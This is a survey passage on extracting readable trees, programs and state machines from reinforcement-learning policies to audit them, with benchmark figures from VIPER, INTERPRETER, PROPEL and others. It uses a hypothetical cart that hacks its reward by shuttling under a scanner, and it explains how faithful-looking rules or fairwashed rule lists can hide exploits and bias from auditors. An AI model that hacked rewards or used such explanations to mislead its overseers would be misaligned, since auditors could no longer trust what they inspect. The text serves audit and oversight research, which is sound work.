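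| Task | Nodes | Rules | Tree's return | Teacher's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 | 385 | 21 | 21 |
| Toy Pong | 31 | 16 | 250 | 250 |
| Cart-pole | 3 | 2 | 200 | 200 |
| Half-cheetah | 9,757 | 4,879 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The first three trees have perfect scores, and the half-cheetah tree scores about 4% below its teacher. Only the cart-pole and toy Pong trees are small enough to read in full. The half-cheetah tree has 4,879 rules, too many for anyone to keep in mind, although following it for a single state takes far fewer tests than the whole tree contains.

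In Atari Pong, Bastani and colleagues also compared VIPER with DAgger by finding the smallest tree that reached a given score. A score of 0 means the players are level, and 21 means the opponent never scores.

| Score | VIPER nodes | DAgger nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

VIPER's trees were between four and 27 times smaller. Gaining the last point, from 20 to 21, made the VIPER tree six times larger. An auditor who accepts a slightly weaker player would have far less to read but might lose the rules for rare situations.

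*Iterative Bounding MDPs* (Topin, Milani and colleagues, 2021) criticizes fitting a tree to a network after training. It argues that the tree can be arbitrarily worse than the network, and can be large because it copies needless intricacies in the network's policy. An auditor may want the tree to keep those intricacies, because one of them could be the exploit.

The Pong tree's inputs also leave out the opponent's paddle. If the teacher used the opponent's position as a cue, the tree would not show it, just as a cart's tree without the lamp as an input would not show that the policy used the lamp.

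### Does the weighting make trees smaller?

*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* contradicts the claim about size. The paper introduces INTERPRETER, which turns extracted trees into short Python programs and can use either DAgger or Q-DAGGER to collect data. In the standard version of Atari Pong, trees with the same number of nodes performed about equally well on average with and without the weights. On simpler control tasks, the two methods also reduced the weighted loss to a similar level.

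One of the paper's three possible explanations is that the weights may not help, or may even lead to larger trees, when the teacher's Q values are poorly estimated. This is plausible because the Atari teachers in these experiments had no Q function, unlike the Pong teacher in the original VIPER experiment, so the weights were computed from action probabilities. A small difference in the formulas may also matter. As printed, INTERPRETER's weight is the average Q value over actions minus the lowest Q value, while VIPER's is V(s) minus the lowest Q value.

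The type of test may also affect the size of the tree. INTERPRETER builds oblique trees, whose tests can compare two features, such as the heights of the ball and the paddle. CART needs many single-feature tests to approximate such a comparison, so oblique tests may save more nodes than the weights do.

The last explanation is that the two groups limited tree size differently. Bastani and colleagues set a maximum depth, while INTERPRETER sets a maximum number of leaves. If an unweighted tree needs one long branch to handle a rare critical state, the depth limit must be high enough to allow long branches everywhere, and CART will fill many of them with unimportant distinctions. With a limit on leaves, CART can extend only some branches, which could remove much of the difference between the methods. The paper does not test the three explanations separately.

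Later evidence favours the weights, at least for teachers with a usable Q function. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse et al., 2025) extracted about 40,000 policies, including trees, linear formulas and small networks. DAgger did better than behaviour cloning, and Q-DAGGER did best on Atari games with symbolic states, where the teachers had been trained by Q-learning. However, only about 400 of the policies were for Atari, and the comparison pooled the returns of all policy types, so it does not show whether weighted trees are smaller.

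Li and colleagues tested the weights without DAgger's extra data, with mixed results. In cart-pole, weighting raised the average return from 167.8 to 181.2 for trees with at most seven nodes, but lowered it from 190.8 to 167.5 for trees with at most 63. In Acrobot, where a two-link arm must swing itself up, the weighted trees did worse at all six sizes. The evidence for collecting states from the tree's own episodes is much stronger. In Pong, VIPER scored −7.6 when it used only the teacher's episodes and about 21 when it also used the tree's.

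### Which states the tree is built for

VIPER's Pong tree matched its teacher's score but visited different states. Li and colleagues measured the difference with the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between distributions that is 0 when they are identical. The discrepancy was 0.34 between the teacher and VIPER's tree, but 0.09 between the teacher and a tree from Dpic, which learned only from the teacher's episodes and scored about as well. Dpic's tree therefore probably reflects the teacher's behavior better.

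VIPER can waste leaves on states that only the teacher reaches. Vos and Verwer (2023) showed this in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, using Frozenlake, a grid of slippery squares with holes. They limited each tree to a depth of three, which allows at most eight leaves. On the 12-by-12 grid, the teacher often went through the right-hand side, and VIPER used some of the tree's leaves to copy the teacher's moves there. The resulting tree was too simple to get the agent that far, and the agent fell into holes on the left.

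Their alternative, OMDT, has no teacher. It gives a solver a complete description of the task and a limit on tree size, and the solver searches for the tree with the highest return. OMDT scored 0.68 on this grid and VIPER scored 0.19, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best possible one. With two hours per task, OMDT did at least as well as VIPER on 11 of 13 tasks, but it was far behind in tic-tac-toe, the task with the most states. An optimal tree, like SYMPOL's trees, is a new agent, so it isn't evidence about an existing network.

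When several agents act together, the states that matter for one agent's tree also depend on what the other agents do. *MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang et al., 2022) tests two extensions of VIPER for this case. The first, IVIPER, extracts one tree at a time while the other agents keep their networks. The second, also called MAVIPER, grows all of a team's trees together, one level at a time, and drops training examples where too few of those trees are likely to choose the right action.

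In one task used to compare MAVIPER with IVIPER, two defenders have to cover two targets, and an adversary doesn't know which target is the real one. The MAVIPER trees mostly divided the targets between the defenders, while both IVIPER trees concentrated on the real target, which could reveal it to the adversary. This difference was visible from the features in the trees. MAVIPER's defenders also succeeded more often against a range of adversaries. MAVIPER's filtering may help a team of trees coordinate, but it is a disadvantage for an audit because it removes some of the teacher's behaviour from the training data.

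### Proving what a tree will do

Bastani and colleagues extracted trees mainly to verify them, that is, to prove that a property holds in every state it covers instead of testing a sample. A tree divides the possible states into regions with straight edges and assigns one action to each, and standard solvers can analyze such regions quickly.

In Atari Pong, Bastani and colleagues calculated how far the numbers describing a state could shift before the tree changed its action. This took less than three seconds for each of five states. For a comparable network, a specialized solver took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the states and failed to finish the fifth within an hour. Kohler and colleagues point out that the tree and the network were checked with very different solvers, so the times are a poor measure of how much more interpretable the tree is. In practice, though, checking the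 tree is still much faster.

Verification can reveal a gap between the reward and what the designer wants. In cart-pole, the reward only requires that the pole stays above a certain height. Bastani and colleagues wanted a stable controller, which would bring the cart and pole to rest at the target position when they start near it. Neither the tree nor the network was stable, although both had perfect scores. The researchers therefore replaced the teacher with a classical controller designed for stability and extracted a three-node tree from it, whose two leaves contain formulas instead of fixed actions. They used a close approximation of the physics to prove that this tree is stable near the target.

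The toy Pong tree had a different problem. It had played 50 perfect games, but Bastani and colleagues wanted to prove that it could never lose. They described the movement of the ball and the paddle's response as a set of linear formulas, then asked a solver named Z3 to find a counterexample to this statement:

*If the ball starts in the upper half of the screen, it returns there within 40 steps.*

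If the statement holds, the tree can play forever, because the statement applies again after each return to the upper half. If Z3 proves that no counterexample exists, the statement is true for all the infinitely many starting positions and speeds it covers.

Z3 found a counterexample. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. Bastani and colleagues traced the failure to a region where the tree chose a clearly bad action, and added a test at the top of the tree that selects a safer action there. Making the paddle one unit longer also solved the problem. After either change, Z3 proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses.

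The same approach would expose the cart's hack. An auditor could use a solver to check whether a cart that starts at the shelves always reaches the truck at 14 metres within, say, 1,000 steps, and the three-rule tree would fail immediately. But the auditor has to think of checking this. If they only proved that the cart passes the scanner regularly, which is also easy, the tree would look successful.

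The flaw in toy Pong was in the tree. Bastani and colleagues note that the original network did not lose in the case Z3 found, although they could not rule out that it loses in others. Someone who took the tree as a description of the network would have wrongly reported that the network loses in that case. Repairing the tree did not change the network, and the final proof applies only to the repaired tree.

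An extracted tree can therefore mislead an auditor by showing a fault that the network lacks, as in toy Pong, or by omitting one that the network has, as when the M-of-N rules for DNA left out most of the network's mistakes. The auditor can easily check for a false alarm by running the network from the state that the solver found. Omitted faults are harder to detect because the tree doesn't indicate which state to try.

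## Programs, mined rules and trees trained directly

VIPER's best tree for Atari Pong has 385 rules, partly because each test can only compare one number with a threshold. Some strategies are much shorter in another notation. Researchers have therefore turned policies into programs with arithmetic, trees that compare two features, machines with a memory, and partial lists of rules. Others train a readable policy directly instead of copying a finished network.

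### Programs that fill in a template

In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) searched for programs that drive a car in TORCS, a racing simulator. The driver receives 29 sensor readings and sets the acceleration and steering. The number of possible programs is unlimited, so the researchers first wrote a template, called a sketch, that only allows programs that switch between PID controllers. A PID controller is a standard engineering device for bringing a reading to a target. It adds three terms, each multiplied by a constant: the current gap between target and reading, the sum of recent gaps, and the latest change in the reading. The search fills in the switching conditions, the sensors and the constants.

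A trained network guides the search:

1. Train a network to drive, and record its readings and actions over one lap.
2. Generate a pool of programs that imitate the record, and start with the one that earns the most reward.
3. Let the current program drive a lap, and label the readings it meets with the network's actions, as DAgger does.
4. List programs with a similar structure, giving priority to short ones, and tune their constants.
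5. Choose the one whose actions are closest to the network's over all the recorded readings.
6. Repeat from step 3 until the reward stops rising.

One of the resulting programs controls the acceleration. Rewritten in plainer notation, it is:

```
if distance from centre line < 0.001:
    target = 0.44
else:
    target = 0.40
acceleration = 3.97 * (target - rpm)
             + 0.01 * (sum of the last five gaps)
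             + 48.79 * (previous rpm - rpm)
```

The program targets a steady engine speed (rpm), slightly lower when the car is off the centre line. It uses only two of the 29 sensors, so it could not show a shortcut that relied on any of the others.

The lap times below, in minutes and seconds, come from an easy track and from Aalborg, a harder one.

| Driver | Easy track | Aalborg |
|---|---|---|
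| Network | 0:54.27 | 1:49.66 |
| Program | 1:01.56 | 2:38.87 |
| Program without conditions | 1:01.60 | 2:45.13 |
| Program found without a teacher | 2:07.09 | none in 12 hours |

The teacher and the template both mattered. Without the template, or without step 3, the search found no program that could finish a lap on either track. The program's condition, the centre-line test, mattered much less. On the easy track, a program with no "if" was only 0.04 seconds slower, so a reader could easily read too much into the test.

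The programs were slower than the network, by 13% on the easy track and 45% on Aalborg, but they also finished laps on four tracks that the search had not used. The network crashed on all four. Verma and colleagues present this as an advantage of programs. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that the programs coped with sharper bends simply because they drove more slowly. The reward for the network was

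β × (speed along the track) − (speed across it) − (speed × distance from the centre line),

with β = 1. They set β to 0.5, which makes speed less valuable, and trained new networks. On the easy track, 13 of 30 networks learned to finish a lap, and about three quarters of those also finished one unseen track and 69% the other. On Aalborg only four of 15 learned to finish, but all four managed both of their unseen tracks.

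The teacher's reward therefore made it reckless, and the program did not reproduce that recklessness. The search makes this omission likely, because it starts from the imitator with the highest reward and stops when the reward no longer rises. This is a sensible way to find a good driver, but an auditor who read the program would wrongly conclude that the teacher drives at a moderate, steady engine speed, and would not expect it to crash at the first unfamiliar bend.

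Rajabpour and colleagues found that inputs had a similar effect in a set of grid puzzles. Earlier networks that took the whole grid as input had failed when the grid grew to 100 by 100 squares. A simple network given only the neighbouring squares and its own last action kept a perfect score in four of five puzzles. Much of the programs' apparent advantage came from having fewer inputs, and so fewer misleading cues.

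Programs have an advantage when a strategy needs a data structure. For mazes with few walls, a method that used a language model to write Python programs found breadth-first search, a textbook algorithm that keeps a queue of squares to visit. The resulting program solved every test maze, including ones with 25 times the area of those used to find it, while a network with memory mostly failed even on the small ones. This was a single run, and the algorithm assumes that the agent can jump between distant squares.

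### Alternating between network and program

A program that imitates a fixed network can be much worse than the network, and small changes to a program's structure offer no gradient to follow towards a better one. PROPEL, which Verma, Le and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, addresses both problems by letting a network improve the program in small steps. The driver in each round is

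h(s) = π(s) + λf(s),

where π is the current program, f is a neural network and λ is a small constant. PROPEL trains f by reinforcement learning while π stays fixed, so the network only learns a correction. It then fits a new program to the actions of the combined driver h, using DAgger, and discards the correction. The next round starts from the new program.

Fitting the program introduces an error each time, and these errors could build up. Verma and colleagues proved that they do not, under the strong assumption that the cost is convex over the space of policies. After T rounds, the average cost of the programs exceeds that of the best possible program by at most an amount of the order of

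σ√(1/T + ε) + β,

where ε limits the fitting error in each round, σ measures the noise in the network's learning signal and β here is its systematic bias. More rounds shrink the first term, but only down to a level that depends on ε.

In TORCS, PROPEL started from a hand-written controller that took 244 seconds to lap the Aalborg track. Over 25 runs, its programs reached a median of 147 seconds, compared with 163 for the 2018 method and 101 for a network trained alone. On the hardest track, the network crashed in 92% of runs and PROPEL's programs in 16%. PROPEL can also produce trees, which were faster than its programs, with a median of 110 seconds on Aalborg, but transferred less well to other tracks.

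When the researchers started with a trained network instead of a hand-written controller, the resulting agents failed on several tracks. PROPEL's final program combines the hand-written controller with corrections from a series of temporary networks, so it does not describe any network that someone might want to audit.

### Trees that compare two features

INTERPRETER is closer to ordinary distillation, but its oblique trees can test the difference between two features. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* motivates this with a map of a Pong network's choices, in which many of the borders between actions are diagonal.

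The number of possible differences grows quickly with the number of features. The symbolic state of Seaquest, a submarine game, has 172 features, which form 14,706 pairs. INTERPRETER therefore first masks every feature that never changes, such as the horizontal positions of the paddles in Pong. In Seaquest, this leaves 54 features and 1,431 pairs. Without masking, the program ran out of memory on Seaquest and two other games.

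Masking can hide goal misgeneralization. In the cart's training, the truck always parked at the north door, so its position would be constant and INTERPRETER would remove it from the program's inputs. The extracted program would send the cart to the north door whether the network had learned to follow the truck or to go north. The two networks behave differently only when the truck parks somewhere else, and the program would have no input for the truck's position.

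After masking, INTERPRETER fits ten trees in succession, keeps the one with the highest return, and rewrites it as nested if-else statements in Python, merging redundant branches. Programs with 16 nodes scored higher than their teachers on simple control tasks and on three Atari games, including Pong. With 64 nodes, or about 32 rules, they matched or beat the teacher in six of eight Atari games. Single-feature trees scored far below the Atari teachers, even with many nodes. The programs also matched the teacher in half-cheetah. VIPER's tree for that task had 9,757 nodes, but the two papers used different teachers.

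INTERPRETER failed to control Walker2d and Hopper, two simulated legged robots, and performed worse than the teacher in Tennis. Two 32-node programs, one for each side of the net, did better there than a single 64-node program. The teacher seems to play two different strategies, and a single small tree cannot represent both.

In the paper's fertilizer example, a program reproduces every action of its teacher but is still hard to interpret. The teacher was a simple human rule for growing maize, which applies 27, 35 and 54 units of fertilizer on days 39, 45 and 80 after planting. INTERPRETER's program matched the rule in every state, but its tests subtract quantities with different units. One test is "nitrogen − days since planting < −39.5", which only means that at least 40 days have passed while the nitrogen figure is 0. Another subtracts the weight of the plants from the nitrogen. The tree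 can use weight as a substitute for the date because the plants grow as the days pass. An agronomist confirmed that the features made sense, but a reader would have trouble recovering the three dates from these tests.

Python is also easy to edit, and changing a line or two corrected several of the Atari programs. In the paper's small user study, machine learning practitioners rated these programs easier to interpret than three alternatives.

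### Machines with a memory

All of these trees choose an action from the current state. A recurrent network also carries a list of numbers, its memory, from one step to the next, so it can act differently in two identical situations. A natural readable form for such a policy is a Moore machine, which has a limited number of internal states, each with one action. What the machine observes determines which internal state comes next. The cart's hack needs two:

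```
FORWARD -- position above 11 --> REVERSE
REVERSE -- position below 9  --> FORWARD
```

A reader of the tree has to trace the cart's movements to discover that it shuttles back and forth. The machine shows the loop directly, and none of its arrows lead to an action such as unloading.

Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, extract such machines in four steps:

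1. Train two small networks to compress the agent's memory and its view of the screen into short codes, in which every entry is −1, 0 or 1, and to restore the originals from the codes.
2. Insert both into the agent, so that all information passes through the codes. If the score drops, train the agent briefly to match its original choices.
3. Run the agent and write down each code for the memory, each code for the screen, and the memory code that follows.
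4. Merge internal states that behave identically, which gives the smallest equivalent machine.

The researchers first tested this on artificial tasks for which they already knew the correct machine, and they recovered it exactly in 11 of 12 cases. Few extraction methods have passed such a direct test.

They then extracted machines from agents that played six Atari games. The smallest machine for Pong had three internal states and ten observations, and still won every point. Each observation always led to the same action, so the agent appeared to react to the screen without using its memory. The machines for Bowling and Freeway had only one observation, so their actions did not depend on the screen. The Freeway agent always moved up. The Bowling agent played a fixed opening and then repeated a fixed sequence, which the researchers say is not obvious from watching it play.

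Two of the six machines scored much lower than the original networks. The Breakout network scored 773, but its best machine scored 423 because it never pressed the fire button after clearing the first board, which the player must do to continue. The codes had lost the information needed at that moment, which shows that a compact copy can miss a state that is rare but decides the rest of the game.

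Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) argue in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* that the smallest machine is often the wrong one to read. Merging states preserves the machine's behaviour but not what each state means, and they found very different Pong screens leading to the same internal state. They therefore keep the large machine and simplify its diagram, for example by replacing a long chain of states that has no branches with a single arrow. This leaves the decision points, where the next step depends on the screen.

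They then use functional pruning to test whether each decision matters. This procedure removes one branch at a time, starting with the least used, and sends the machine down the most common branch instead. If the score doesn't drop, they leave the branch out. In all seven Atari games they studied, pruning removed every decision point without lowering the score, including all 102 in one Space Invaders machine. The pruned machines play a fixed list of moves regardless of what is on the screen.

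In Pong, one machine had a single decision point, which it reached once per round. The researchers traced the choice to a tiny difference in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds. Either branch won the point, so the observation that determined the choice had no strategic value. The researchers compare this to a driver who picks one of two equally good routes according to whether the temperature is an odd or even number.

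These results give opposite accounts of how agents play Pong. The smallest machine suggests that the agent watches the screen and needs no memory, while pruning shows that a fixed sequence of moves, played without seeing the screen, does just as well. Both accounts fit because the researchers used versions of the games without randomness. The same moves always lead to the same screens, so the time and the screen carry the same information, and the score is not enough to tell which one an agent relies on. A perfect score in such a game is also weak evidence of skill, since the agent may have memorized a solution. Pruning does not prove that it did, and the original agents did respond to the screen. Whether this would have helped them in a game with randomness is a separate question.

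Danesh and colleagues got different results in environments with randomness. Their pruned cart-pole machines kept two decision points with a clear purpose, such as pushing right once the pole's velocity passes a threshold. In Lunar Lander, where a craft must land safely, one machine kept 184 of its 195 decision points after pruning, so the observations clearly mattered, but the machine was too large to summarize. For Atari games with randomness, different episodes produced mostly separate sets of internal states. The researchers could not tell whether their method had failed or the networks store many memorized sequences.

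### Rules for part of a policy

A tree or machine has to give an action in every situation, which is one reason it grows large. LEGIBLE, the method of Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, in *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, collects only rules that are reliable and leaves the rest of the policy unexplained. It records 600 episodes and estimates which features influence each action. A standard rule learner then looks for rules that favour the influential features. LEGIBLE keeps a rule if it is right at least 90% of the time and applies in at least 1% of cases. Some rules describe what the agent does, and others what it avoids. A typical rule from a Pac-Man agent is:

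*If there is a wall to the north, do not go north.*

The next step uses knowledge about the game that the agent may not have learned. Pac-Man works the same way in all four directions, so a person specifies that LEGIBLE may rotate any rule by 90 degrees. Rotating the example rule gives three more, for walls to the east, south and west. In the driving tasks, a rule about changing to the left lane gives one about changing to the right.

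Finally, LEGIBLE enforces one such family of rules while the network plays, blocking or forcing actions where the rules apply. If the average return rises significantly, the network had learned the right behaviour in one situation but not in its mirror images. This happened in one Pac-Man level with the rule against going north into a wall when there is no food there. The versions the agents had learned for other directions had several extra conditions.

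Between 8% and 16% of rule families revealed a weakness in the six Pac-Man levels, and between 5% and 16% did in five driving tasks. The 5% figure means little, because a few tests in a hundred can succeed by chance at the significance threshold of 0.05. At most 4% of random rules of similar length revealed a weakness in Pac-Man, which suggests that the symmetries helped there. But in three of the driving tasks, random rules found more weaknesses than LEGIBLE. Enforcing several useful families together raised the average return in a small Pac-Man level from 1,024 to 1,269. Training the network for twice as long did not improve the return.

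LEGIBLE counts a behaviour as a weakness if changing it raises the reward that the agent trained on, so it cannot recognize a reward hack. For the cart, a rule that made it turn back sooner and pass the scanner more often would count as an improvement. An auditor could use the same method with a different score. If blocking "reverse" beyond 11 metres increased the number of parcels on the truck, the auditor would have good reason to suspect the rule about reversing. The auditor would need a measure of what the designer wants, but only for testing, where someone can count parcels by hand.

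### Training the tree itself

SYMPOL chooses actions with a decision tree and no neural network, which makes training harder. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which adjusts each number in the direction that improves the result. This doesn't work on an ordinary tree, because moving a threshold slightly usually changes no action, so the gradient is zero. CART avoids gradients by choosing its tests one at a time, which can produce a poor tree overall, as Marton (2026) explains in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*.

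SYMPOL adjusts all the tests together. For a feature x and a threshold τ, it computes

S = 1 / (1 + e^−(x − τ)),

which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as x passes τ, and rounds the result to 0 or 1 to decide which branch to take. When it calculates the gradient, it ignores the rounding and uses the slope of the smooth curve. If x is 0.2 below the threshold, S is 0.45 and rounds to 0, but the slope is about 0.25, so the algorithm can tell which way to move τ. It chooses features similarly. Each test holds a score for every feature and uses only the one with the highest score, while the gradient adjusts the scores until another feature may take over. At every moment of training, the policy is an ordinary tree with one feature per test.

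SYMPOL trains the tree with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that makes actions more likely if they turned out better than expected. A neural network estimates the expected outcome, but it does not choose actions and is not needed after training. Changing a test near the top of the tree can redirect a large share of states at once, which makes learning unstable. To limit this, SYMPOL gradually increases the amount of experience it collects between updates, up to 128 times the initial amount.

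One of its trees drives a car out of a valley whose slope is too steep to climb directly. The main rule is:

*If the car is moving left, accelerate left. If it is moving right, accelerate right.*

The car thus swings higher each time until it gets out. Further tests on its position set how hard it accelerates, which saves fuel.

*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* reports that its directly trained trees had about 50 nodes on average after pruning. They matched a neural network's return of 500 in cart-pole, nearly matched it in the valley task (94 against 95), and beat it in a grid world with lava (0.95 against 0.76), but did worse in Lunar Lander (−57 against 241). The paper also measures how much return other methods lose when they convert a policy into a tree, and describes a grid-world agent whose tree showed that the agent had learned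 to follow a wall instead of finding the goal.

### Replacing a network or auditing it

SYMPOL's tree is itself the agent, so any fault in the tree or proof about it also applies to the agent. This is a strong reason to train a tree directly if the designer has not yet chosen a policy and a small tree can handle the task. The agent can still hack its reward, because the tree learns from the proxy reward.

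When a network performs far better than a directly trained tree, as in Lunar Lander, people will want to use the network. Inspecting the tree cannot replace auditing the network, because the two were trained separately.

The other methods preserve the network's behaviour to different degrees. Koul and colleagues build their machine inside the network and train it to match the network's choices, yet it still failed to preserve the restart in Breakout. INTERPRETER trains trees to imitate the network from outside and keeps the one that scores best. The 2018 racing programs also imitate the network, but the search for them favours reward, so they drive more carefully than the network. PROPEL has no fixed teacher. Methods that are freer to depart from a network can produce better policies, but that freedom makes them less useful for finding out what is wrong with it.

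A directly trained tree can still help an audit by testing the reward. Suppose someone trains a small tree on the cart's scanner points and it learns to shuttle under the scanner. This proves that shuttling increases the reward, so the auditor knows to look for it in the network. If the tree delivers the parcels instead, the network may still be exploiting the reward. Rajabpour and colleagues note that networks tend to optimize their reward more thoroughly than programs do, so a network may find an exploit that is too intricate for a tree with 50 nodes.

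## What theory says extracted rules can reveal

An auditor reads an extracted tree to learn about the network it imitates. This can fail in several ways, some of which follow from simple arithmetic and apply to any network. A tree with very high fidelity can omit a rare exploit, and weighting the states as VIPER does can bring the exploit back into the tree but drop other faults from it. Proving that rules hold in every state can take too long to be practical. Even perfect rules describe only what the agent does, so the auditor still needs to know what the designer wanted.

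### How a faithful tree can omit an exploit

Suppose a second cart delivers its parcels properly most of the time. When the aisle behind it is empty, however, it sometimes reverses after passing the scanner, so that the scanner reads the same label again. A record of 10,000 states contains 50 in which it reverses like this and 9,950 in which it does what the designer wants. A tree that gets all 9,950 right and all 50 wrong has a fidelity of

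9,950 / 10,000 = 99.5%.

This tree drives every parcel straight to the truck, and a reader would find nothing wrong with it.

Fidelity offers more protection when the exploit is common. Let p be the exploit's share of the recorded states and F the tree's fidelity. In the worst case, all the disagreements between tree and network fall on the exploit. The tree must therefore match the network in at least

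1 − (1 − F)/p

of the exploit states, whenever this number is positive. For the second cart it is zero. Guaranteeing a match in 90% of the exploit states would take a fidelity of 99.95%. The first cart's hack might fill 95% of its record, and there a fidelity of only 90% guarantees a match in about 89% of the exploit states.

Disagreements could fall anywhere, but methods that favour short rules tend to put them on rare behaviour. CORELS, a program that learns rule lists, is one of these. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, describe how it searches for the list with the lowest value of

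error + λ × number of rules,

where error is the share of cases that the list gets wrong and λ is a penalty for length. Their own experiments used penalties of 0.005 and 0.01. At 0.01, an extra rule has to correct more than 1% of the cases to be worth including. A rule for the second cart's reversals could correct at most 0.5%, so the best list would leave it out even though the program had seen all 50 examples.

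The record may also contain no reversals. If reversals were spread evenly, 600 states picked at random would have a 95% chance of including at least one. But exploits often come in clusters. If the cart reversed in only one episode out of 100, a record of 20 episodes would contain no reversals about 82% of the time.

If the recorded states include the exploit, an auditor can find it with little effort by checking where the tree and the network disagree. The tree with 99.5% fidelity differs from the network in only 50 recorded states, and in all of them the network reverses while the tree drives forward. Calculating fidelity separately for each action would also reveal this, because the tree matches none of the network's reversals.

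### What weighting by the proxy keeps and loses

VIPER weights each state by V(s) minus the lowest Q(s, a), both measured in proxy return. The effect on an exploit is derived from this formula rather than measured in an experiment.

Suppose the gap between the best and worst actions is 100 in the 50 exploit states and 1 in the other 9,950. The exploit's expected share of the new training set is

(50 × 100) / (50 × 100 + 9,950 × 1) = 5,000 / 14,950 ≈ 33%,

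compared with 0.5% of the original record. A tree that ignored the exploit would now get a third of its training examples wrong, so the fitting procedure has a strong reason to spend a test on it. With a gap of 10 instead of 100, the share would be about 5%.

An exploit that earns many points does not always have a large gap, because the gap measures how many points a single wrong action loses if the teacher then takes over again. When the first cart makes a wrong move under the scanner, it loses a few seconds and then carries on collecting points. Its gap is large only where one action would stop it from earning points for good, for example if it could unload its only parcel. The weights therefore favour exploits that depend on a single decision. They help less with a repeated routine like the first cart's, but such a routine rarely needs the extra weight. The second cart's reversals are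 more of a problem, because they are rare and each earns only one extra point. Their gap could well be close to 1, which would leave them at about 0.5% of the training set.

Harm that does not affect the proxy can disappear altogether. Suppose that in another 50 states a box of glassware lies in the aisle, and the cart can drive over it or around it with almost no effect on its scanner points. If the gap is 0.01 in those states and 1 in the other 9,950, their share is

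(50 × 0.01) / (50 × 0.01 + 9,950 × 1) ≈ 0.005%.

A training set of 10,000 examples would contain half of one such example on average. Whether the tree went over the box or around it would depend on what its other rules happened to imply, so the tree could go around the box while the network went over it and crushed the glassware. The bound that Bastani and colleagues proved would not rule this out, because it limits only the loss of proxy return.

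The weight depends on the worst available action, so an unrelated option can change this result. If the cart could also switch itself off and forfeit the rest of the day's points, the states with the glassware would have a large gap. The tree would then probably copy the network's route over the box. When VIPER has to use log probabilities instead of Q values, a harmful habit can get a high weight because the network is very consistent about it.

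An auditor could extract one tree with the weights and one without, then compare them. The weighted tree concentrates on decisions that matter for the proxy, and the unweighted tree on common ones. The auditor could also replace the weights with estimates of the harm a wrong action could do, but this requires some idea of which harms to look for.

### Choosing among equally faithful rules

Two trees can have the same fidelity but be wrong about different states. For the second cart, one tree might omit the 50 reversals, and another might include them but get 50 ordinary states wrong. Both have a fidelity of 99.5%, but only the tree with the reversals shows the auditor the exploit.

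Aïvodji and colleagues showed how someone could abuse this freedom. They imagined a company whose model makes biased decisions about people and which has to explain those decisions to an auditor. They measured unfairness as

|P(yes for group 1) − P(yes for group 2)|,

the difference between the shares of each group that get a "yes". Their algorithm, LaundryML, adds unfairness to the quantity that CORELS minimizes, so the search prefers rule lists that imitate the model but look fairer than it is. It produced 600 candidates for each of two datasets. From those with at most half the model's unfairness, the researchers picked the one with the highest fidelity.

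| Prediction | Groups compared | Fidelity | Unfairness of the rules | Unfairness of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earns over $50,000 | Men and women | 90.8% | 0.058 | 0.13 |
| Will reoffend | Racial groups | 74.8% | 0.080 | 0.17 |

A separate auditing tool ranked gender as the second most important feature in the income model and the least important in the rule list.

The reoffending result is weak evidence of a threat, because a careful auditor would not trust rules that disagree with the model in a quarter of cases. The income result is more worrying. If the two groups are the same size, changing a share d of all decisions can shift the unfairness by up to 2d. Disagreements in 9.2% of cases could therefore shift it by up to 0.184, which is more than the model's unfairness of 0.13. Under the same assumption, only a fidelity above 96.4% would have ruled out the reduction from 0.13 to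 0.058.

Rules that explain a single decision can be chosen even more freely, because they only have to imitate the model near one case. The researchers used LaundryML to try to justify the rejections of women in the income data. For every woman they tried, it found a rule list that agreed with the rejection and showed no unfairness among similar people.

Testing the rules on new people may not expose the deception. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) found that misleading rules could justify a model's later decisions about people outside the original group. Misleading rules fitted to one model could also justify another model's decisions, so a company could use them without fitting rules to its own model's predictions.

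An honest auditor can make the same choice by accident. An auditor who picks the shortest tree for the second cart, or the one that makes most sense as a way to deliver parcels, would favour the tree without the reversals. Picking by highest proxy return would favour the tree with them, since each reversal earns a point.

The 2021 paper measures the risk by finding the range of unfairness among all explanations with high fidelity. An auditor could do the same for the cart by taking many trees with at least 99% fidelity and counting how often each one scans a parcel twice. If some trees never do it and others do it every day, high fidelity isn't enough to show whether the network does it. The auditor should then watch the network itself, which someone who receives only the company's rules cannot do.

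### The difficulty of checking every state

These doubts would disappear if the auditor could prove that the rules hold in every possible state. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) studies this problem for networks of ReLU units, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Checking whether a rule always holds is co-NP-complete, even if each condition concerns only one input. A single state in which the network breaks a rule disproves it, and such a state is quick to check once found. But no known method can confirm every true rule in polynomial time, which means time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Such a method exists only if P = NP, which is an open question.

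The proof turns a logic puzzle, made up of conditions on true-or-false variables, into a network. The network's output reaches 1 only if some choice of values satisfies all the conditions, so the rule "the output is always below 1" is true exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A fast way to check rules would therefore also solve these puzzles quickly, and solving them is one of the standard hard problems in computer science.

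Checking a network against a rule is difficult because its units can be on or off in so many combinations. Once the on-off pattern is fixed, the network reduces to linear formulas, and a computer can quickly find any state that breaks the rule. But 40 units have about a trillion patterns. Solvers can often, but not always, skip most of them. The solver that Bastani and colleagues ran on a Pong network did not finish one of its five checks within an hour.

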